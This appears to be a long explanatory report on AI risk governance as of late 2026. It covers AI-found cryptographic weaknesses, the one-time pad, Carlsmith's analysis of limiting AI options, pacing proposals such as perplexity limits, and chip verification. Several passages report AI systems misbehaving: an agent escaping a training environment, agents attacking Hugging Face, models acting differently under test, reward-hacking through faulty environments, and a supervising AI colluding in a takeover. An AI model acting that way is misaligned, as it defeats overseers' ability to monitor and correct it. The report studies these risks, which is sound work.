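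Barten's most serious objection is that too much would need protecting. He imagines an AI that kills 1 percent of the world's people, about 80 million, and frightens the rest into submission. To rule that out, governments would have to secure everything an AI could use against people on that scale, from chemical weapons to food supplies. An attacker needs only one weak point. If a thousand facilities each independently had a 99.9 percent chance of holding out, the chance that they all held out would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

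The calculation assumes that a single failure is enough for catastrophe, which is true of some biological laboratories but not of most power stations. Defenders could therefore start with the few places where one failure might kill millions. Barten suggests, for example, that governments could reduce the number of people with access to the worst weapons, ensure that an AI would have to persuade more people to gain access to those weapons, and track how good AI models are becoming at manipulation, hacking and weapons design. These steps would also be useful against human enemies, so governments could justify them without first settling whether superintelligence is coming.

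### What AI did to hard problems in 2026

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis depends partly on some problems being too hard for any computer. Computer scientists usually lack the tools to prove that, so they assume certain problems are hard, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, including the strong exponential-time hypothesis, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

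Ten years later AI disproved that one. It concerns problems like 3-SAT, in which somebody has n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, and must find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, in proportion to

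n × log log n ÷ √(log n).

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that this refutes both the ordinary and strong hypotheses. An internal Claude model also found a refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The result has almost no practical effect. With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, the exponent in the formula equals n for 65,536 switches and falls to half of n only at 2^256 switches. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route for a travelling salesman.

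Two further assumptions were disproved the same month. One was that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers, can't be solved in substantially fewer than n^2 steps. The other was a similar claim about finding the shortest paths between all points in a network. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note from two years earlier on why experts believed both. The main reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which the note concedes is not mathematical evidence. The new method lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992. Even with no overhead, that saves about 1 percent of the work for a list of a million numbers.

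None of these results breaks a cipher. But most ciphers are considered secure because human experts have failed to break them, and these results show that such failure is weak evidence that an AI would fail too.

A more directly relevant announcement about cryptography came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption now used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are as old as the encryption, but nobody had publicly reported them. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing power an attack would need.

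AIvan had therefore reached the third step of the example by late 2026, at least in part, and Alice and Bob would be right to change algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI are doing so too, and have moved their target date from several years away to the first half of 2027. But the new algorithms also depend on problems that people only assume are hard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened one candidate, HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

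| Defence | What its security rests on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the cryptography now in use | Assumed hardness | AI has found weaknesses, with details withheld |
| NIST's post-quantum standards | Assumed hardness of different problems | The December findings do not affect them |
| HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme | Assumed hardness | AI has significantly weakened it |
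| AES, the most widely used cipher with a shared key | Decades of failed attacks | AI has improved an attack on a shortened version only |
| One-time pad, correctly used | A proof | No algorithm can break it |

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is a very good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes, because engineers are choosing the next generation of algorithms anyway and a strong attacker will expose the bad ones before everybody depends on them. He makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptography relies on, or that "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world where people who already share a secret key can communicate safely, but strangers have no secure way to agree on one over an open line. Online shopping would not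 be secure in that world, though an army could still protect its messages by delivering keys by courier.

Green is surely right about the AI of 2026. His argument is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because surviving attacks by one generation of AI is only moderate evidence of surviving attacks by the next.

AI can also prove that limits exist. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. OpenAI also proved that no arithmetic method can multiply large n-by-n grids of numbers in fewer than about n^2.25 steps, which matches a method it had found in October. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that somebody would prove 2.25 optimal. These results help Vermeer and Heitzenrater's case, since AI might one day prove some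 of the limits they assume. It hasn't yet done so for any cipher in common use. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that a cipher is secure, because it would show only that some cases of a problem are hard, whereas a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find.

People would also have to check that an AI had proved the right thing. A computer can confirm each step of a formal proof, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a great deal depends on how the theorem is worded, which often takes a human expert to judge. An untrusted AI could offer a valid proof of a statement slightly weaker than the one its overseers needed.

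### Why the one-time pad still works

A four-bit message can show how a one-time pad works. Suppose Alice's message is 1011 and her random key is 0110. She compares them digit by digit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, which gives 1101. Bob, who has the same key, repeats the step on 1101 and gets 1011 back.

AIvan sees only 1101. There are sixteen possible messages, and each of them would produce 1101 under exactly one of the sixteen possible keys. For example, the message 0000 goes with the key 1101. Alice picked her key at random, so all sixteen keys were equally likely, and 1101 tells AIvan nothing about which message she sent. In symbols, for every message m and every encrypted text c,

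P(m given c) = P(m).

AIvan can still guess the message from what he knows about Alice, but he could have guessed just as well without intercepting anything. There is no hidden pattern to find, so he can't do better with greater intelligence, a new algorithm or a quantum computer.

The proof holds only if Alice uses the pad correctly. If she uses the same key for two messages, AIvan can combine the encrypted texts so that the key cancels out. This leaves the two messages mixed together, and he can often separate them because ordinary language is predictable. If her random digits come from a predictable source, he may predict them too, and unknown physics could still help him do this. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who knows that the message is 1011 can flip the first encrypted digit in transit so that Bob reads 0011, so Alice needs a separate code to prove that nobody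 has altered the message.

Delivering the keys is the largest practical obstacle, but it is manageable for a few important links. Phone-quality speech uses 64,000 bits a second, so a one-terabyte drive holds enough random digits for about 35,000 hours of conversation. A government could send such a drive to a missile base by courier. But linking a thousand sites, with a separate pad for each pair, would take almost half a million pads.

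A one-time pad would therefore make sense for nuclear command and a few similar uses. But it only keeps messages secret. It can't stop an AI from deceiving the officer who writes the order or sabotaging the power supply, and most of what Barten wants to protect is equipment that has to keep running.

### Whether only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the problem of preventing a takeover into shaping an AI's motivations and limiting its options. Developers can limit its options by restricting its abilities or by changing its surroundings, as the RAND safeguards do. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* identifies the main difficulty as a superintelligence that might use strategies people can't block in advance because they would never have thought of them, or can't stop in time because they wouldn't recognise them as dangerous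 even while watching them unfold.

This is why it matters whether security is proven or assumed. The proof for the one-time pad applies to every possible codebreaker, including those with strategies nobody has imagined, so Alice does not need to list the strategies they might use. Most defences have no such proof. A guard, for example, looks for the tricks he has heard of and could miss a new one.

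Detection is also limited because inspection costs money and takes time. Suppose people can check only one in every thousand of an AI's actions. If the AI needs five harmful actions to escape, there is a 99.5 percent chance that nobody checks any of them (0.999^5). If it needs a thousand, that chance falls to 37 percent. But an AI that could complete all thousand in a few seconds would escape before anyone responded. Detection helps only if people can still act, for example by shutting the machines down.

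Carlsmith therefore finds it worryingly plausible, though not obviously true, that only another superintelligence could stop a superintelligence. Developers could use AI systems they trust to supervise ones they do not. But if the supervisors have to be superintelligent too, they might cooperate with the AI they are supposed to stop and take over, and people would have no other defence.

He doubts that people helped only by fairly weak AI could reliably restrain a full superintelligence in the real world. He is more hopeful about systems near or somewhat above human level, and thinks researchers have neglected limits on AI's options partly because they were thinking only of the extreme case. The RAND safeguards look most promising in that middle range, where a clever person could still have come up with most of an AI's plans.

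Imperfect safeguards can also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because they lower its chance of success. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 10. It then gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If people raise the value of cooperation to 30, for instance by promising it computing time for its own projects, that chance must be above 30 percent.

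Carlsmith sees several problems with such bargains. People may not know what the AI wants, and the AI has to believe they will keep their promise. He is more optimistic about rewards people can deliver soon, such as better working conditions, than about promises for the distant future. An AI whose goals require control of everything would have no reason to accept any offer people could reasonably make.

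### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of an all-powerful superintelligence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but can do far more because they have better technology. On this view, an AI could become very capable without becoming powerful, as long as people control what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar measures from safety engineering and computer security, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the permissions it needs for its task.

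Chess offers an illustration. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the playing strength of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, at about 3,500 on the Elo rating scale, against roughly 2,500 for a grandmaster. The post estimates that starting without its queen would reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1,500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score

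1 ÷ (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003,

or about one point in every 300 games. A large enough disadvantage in resources can thus outweigh an enormous advantage in skill. The estimate may exaggerate the effect, because a program designed to play from behind could set traps for human opponents instead of playing as if they were perfect. And in chess neither player can persuade the other to hand over a queen.

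That last difference is the main weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Intelligence is one way to get power, since it helps with inventing technology, making money and winning allies. They are right that this takes time, because inventors have to run experiments and build things, and that the delay gives people time to notice. But people also give AI power voluntarily. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to invent anything first, because OpenAI had already given them computers and the ability to act on their own.

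Companies decide how many permissions to give an AI, so in principle they could limit the power of even a very capable one. This would make it less useful, as a strict box would, so competition would push companies to hand over more control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to do so slowly in work where mistakes have serious consequences, because regulators and customers demand evidence of safety first. If they are wrong, companies may not limit an AI's power even when engineers know how to.

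## The case for tightening limits step by step as AI improves

MIRI would halt AI development near its present level, while RAND's researchers want to prepare safeguards for a superintelligence that somebody may build anyway. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI favour a middle course, in which developers would keep building more capable systems but measure what each one can do and go on to the next only when their safeguards match it. In 2026 supporters began to call this "pacing" the frontier.

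In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would need far stronger protection against theft and misuse than one that could only draft letters. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

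### Why not simply stop

A halt would give up whatever better AI could do for people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. MIRI's draft would let drug research continue, but with models no stronger than today's. If Amodei is even partly right, a halt lasting decades would leave a great many people to die of diseases that better AI could have cured.

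Developers also learn things from real systems that they could not work out beforehand. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment at OpenAI in September 2026, and that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. A strict halt would have prevented the escape, but OpenAI would also not have had that agent to study.

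The approach also requires little from governments at first. A company can postpone a training run without a treaty, a register of chips or inspectors from a rival country. Amodei's September plan starts with the easiest step: companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

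Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first argument has much to do with feasibility, and it counts against a halt that excludes China. MIRI also opposes that kind of halt.

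Tightening limits step by step requires developers to recognise danger in time. MIRI doubts that they can, and danger is harder to recognise in models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, its use inside the company or its release. The law would also slow recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei points out that this is a matter of degree, since companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data. The danger he has in mind is a model that builds its own successor, which builds another, with nobody involved or able to follow the process.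 He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and that an agency be able to lengthen the wait.

Anthropic then took some steps on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up.

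Amodei considers pausing pretraining for six weeks a substantial sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the medians from the group's model of AI progress.

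| Step | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities in general by a median of only 2 to 3 days, so about 95 percent of the delay disappears. The main assumption is that research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving algorithms and data, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the November run would have. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they keep the newest model out of the research itself, but their estimates assume that companies apply them to model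 after model. The longer wait would also have to begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

The 2 to 3 days are a fair estimate of how much time Anthropic's six-week delay gave the world, but not a good measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, because Amodei's stated purpose was to protect the weights and improve alignment. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the wait did not delay dangerous capabilities at all.

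Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The table supports him. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a 60- to 90-day wait that delayed American companies by 3.5 to 5 months would use up about a third to four fifths of a 6- to 12-month lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed.

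### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin sets out the proposal's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

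Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads part of a sentence and gives the four word fragments that actually come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplied together, these make 0.05. Because there are four fragments, the perplexity is the fourth root of 1 ÷ 0.05:

20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1

On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely options. A better model might give the same fragments probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, for a perplexity of 1.7. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the first model's loss is about 0.75 and the better model's is about 0.51.

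An important advantage of limiting perplexity is that the limit applies to the result of pretraining, however little compute the developer used. A compute threshold weakens as algorithms improve. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers a perplexity limit for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities to appear when the loss on OpenAI's test code is between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki admits he doesn't know what those abilities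 will be.

The window is narrow. OpenAI's loss would take about eleven months to fall by 0.02 at the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for the period before February 2026, but about seven weeks at the rate since then. Companies would have to settle the limit well before reaching the window, because seven weeks is very little time for rivals to negotiate one.

A perplexity score also doesn't measure a model's ability relative to a person's, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

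### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and arguing that a limit on loss alone would work badly. It would miss what models learn through reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his comparisons between OpenAI models:

- GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 142.5.
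- GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

As the limit on loss was lowered, it would therefore at some point have stopped GPT-4.5 while still allowing o3, the more capable model. Even stronger evidence against using perplexity as the only measure is that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have permitted most of the company's progress over nearly three years.

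Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every fragment containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but a milder version shows how sensitive the measure is. If one fragment in a hundred contained a Z, and the model gave each of those a probability of one in a billion, its loss would rise by about 0.2, which is more than a year of progress even at OpenAI's recent pace. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

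Honest companies would also get different scores for equally good models, because they divide text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 96, but one divides it into 120 fragments and the other into 160. Their average losses per fragment would be 0.8 and 0.6, so a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test.

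A harder problem is that perplexity rewards caution as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model always gives the correct fragment a probability of 0.45 and some wrong fragment 0.46. Its best guess is always wrong, but its perplexity is 2.2. Another model gives the correct fragment 0.9 three times out of four and 0.01 the fourth time. Its best guess is right three quarters of the time, but its one confident mistake raises its perplexity to 3.4. Real models rarely differ so neatly, but small differences in perplexity still deserve little weight.

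Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. If a practice task is badly designed, a model can earn its reward by cheating, and training then teaches it to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that companies could also discover better training methods while the limit is in place.

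This last problem affects almost any limit. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while a limit held for two years, the first training run afterwards would be as effective as one with nine times the compute. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang, and warn that a spy could steal it or a company could break the agreement to exploit it. They still favour the perplexity limit, because time gained now may be worth more than the time lost in a later burst, and the limit might never be lifted all at once. But they suspect existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build smarter AI despite the limit.

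Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear. But a developer can measure the first two only once the model exists, and Kaplan grants that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength. Neither company has yet named a number at which it would stop, and they disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki never proposed perplexity as the only measure.

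### Whether companies will keep their promises

Competition gives every company a reason to abandon a costly limit. Imagine two companies that would each gain 8 if both waited and 5 if neither did. A company that waited alone would gain 2, while its rival gained 10. Each would do better by going ahead, whatever the other did, so both would end up with 5 instead of 8. Promising to wait would not change these gains, but a fine of more than 3 for going ahead would make waiting the better choice in every case.

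Anthropic has already given up one such promise. Its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*), but version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a change from a fixed trigger to more flexible responses, and cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided safety commitments from any laboratory were worthless.

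Anthropic's defence was that pausing alone could do harm. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). That may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement nine months later that it was delaying its own training run. The two positions are consistent only if the delay is short enough to leave Anthropic near the front. By its own reasoning, then, Anthropic can't be relied on for a long pause unless its competitors pause too.

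Both companies accept this and therefore want common rules. OpenAI argues that cautious laboratories fall behind without them, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei also believes that good examples spread through a "race to the top". Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Voluntary policies can also become law. GovAI says frameworks like Anthropic's provided a basis for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

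Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that even the highest standard of responsibility so far is much too low. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A leading company would benefit from rules that kept every company in its current position, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rules but not for going without them.

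Amodei's proposed law would partly meet Karpf's objection. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied could still be sued for negligence. Lifland expects bitter disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather give governments that power than trust companies to judge their own work. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can revise its commitments whenever it likes. Anthropic (2026) lists five versions of its scaling policy that took effect between February and July.

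## Whether limits on chips, training and research can be verified

A country that agrees to limit AI has to convince its rivals that it is complying, and they are unlikely to take its word for it. Inspectors for a treaty like MIRI's would have four jobs, roughly from easiest to hardest: count new chips as factories make them, find the chips that already exist, establish what the chips are being used for, and look for banned research.

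Policy proposals often mention kill switches and tamper-proof meters without discussing whether anyone can build them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 ways to control AI through its hardware, some of which are listed below.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring of large sites, export controls |
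| Needs engineering but no new science | A registry of chips, software that checks where a chip is, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs years of research | Chips that reliably count their own operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches inside chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments give a cryptographic signature |

These are one computer scientist's ratings of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private. The pattern is still discouraging, because two governments that distrust each other would need several tools that nobody has finished. A regulator that supervises mostly law-abiding companies at home can manage with existing tools.

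### Counting new chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip and track it to a declared data centre. They could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying grids of numbers.

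Treaty inspectors have monitored factories before. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let each side keep inspectors at the gates of certain missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chip inspectors would have to work inside the plant, because a chip fits in a pocket and they couldn't tell what it can do by looking at it. If a plant refused to admit them, the draft treaty would stop it from making AI chips.

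Inspectors could count chips accurately at the factory and still not know who has them if the buyer lies. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes how Huawei, a Chinese company under US export controls, allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Small counting errors also matter because so many chips are made. Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, the equivalent of 2,000 H100s would go missing from one company in three months.

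### Finding the chips that already exist

Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can detect their substations, power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find small sites, the authorities would have to compare sales records with what owners declared and interview people such as cooling technicians. The authorities could also buy old chips, including broken ones that somebody might repair.

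These methods work well when a government wants to find chips on its own territory, but much less well when it is hiding them, because foreign inspectors would depend on its records and its permission to enter buildings.

The best evidence of how many chips can go missing comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Indictments and journalists' investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The think tank CNAS (2025) earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

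Investigators can use mismatches between countries' customs records to decide where to look for chip smuggling, though a mismatch doesn't prove it. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Inspectors can also be fooled on site. In December 2026 the US Justice Department accused a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the scheme used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone. If that is true, inspectors need to do more than count servers. They need to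 test whether each one works and is the one on their list.

Smuggling shows that the United States can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is weaker evidence of how many would go missing under a treaty. One American agency with very few staff enforces the export controls, and China has no reason to help it. Under a treaty, Chinese police would also be looking for unregistered chips, unless their own government was cheating.

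### Checking a chip's location

Governments could also have chips report where they are. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip's secret key can answer, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, at about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but not nearer.

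Ansari cites an estimate that checking chips' locations with pings would take several dozen servers and less than a million dollars over several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check and found that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that across more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. He still recommends inspections as a supplement because pings have serious limitations.

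The check locates a chip's secret key rather than the chip itself. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone who holds a chip may be able to extract its key and have a device elsewhere answer the check in the chip's place. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. Existing chips would also need new software, which their owners could refuse to install. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. As Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for somebody with ties to China.

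The US Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering for its annual defence bill in November 2026, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Still, his account is more believable than the association's doubts, because the physics is simple and recent chips already have the necessary security features.

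### How many missing chips matter

A secret project doesn't need a large share of the world's chips. At 40 percent of its top speed, one H100 running for a year performs about

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP.

Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chips that could finish it in a year.

| Secret training run | H100s needed for a year | Cost at 2025 prices | Electricity for the chips |
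|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | $2.5 million | 56 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | $25 million | 560 kilowatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | $250 million | 5,600 kilowatts |

The electricity column assumes 700 watts for each chip. Cooling and the rest of the servers might double that, bringing the 80-chip cluster to about 110 kilowatts. Many supermarkets use more, so no electricity company would find it suspicious. The language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, needed a similar amount of power. Ansari reports that its training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average.

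The 8,000-chip cluster would use about 11 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes. It would need a substantial grid connection and is close to the size that intelligence services can probably find. Electricity monitoring therefore starts to be useful for detecting secret runs of around 10^26 FLOP a year, but it is nearly useless for runs a hundred times smaller. It also can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites.

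A cheater willing to train for two years instead of one could finish the same run with half as many chips. Newer chips also do more work per watt. On MIRI's faster assumptions, each cluster in the table could be 40% of its listed size.

The table also shows roughly how many missing chips inspectors could tolerate. To rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, they must know that no group has gathered 8,000 chips. For 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, the number is 80. Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China for 36 clusters of 8,000, or more than 3,600 clusters of 80.

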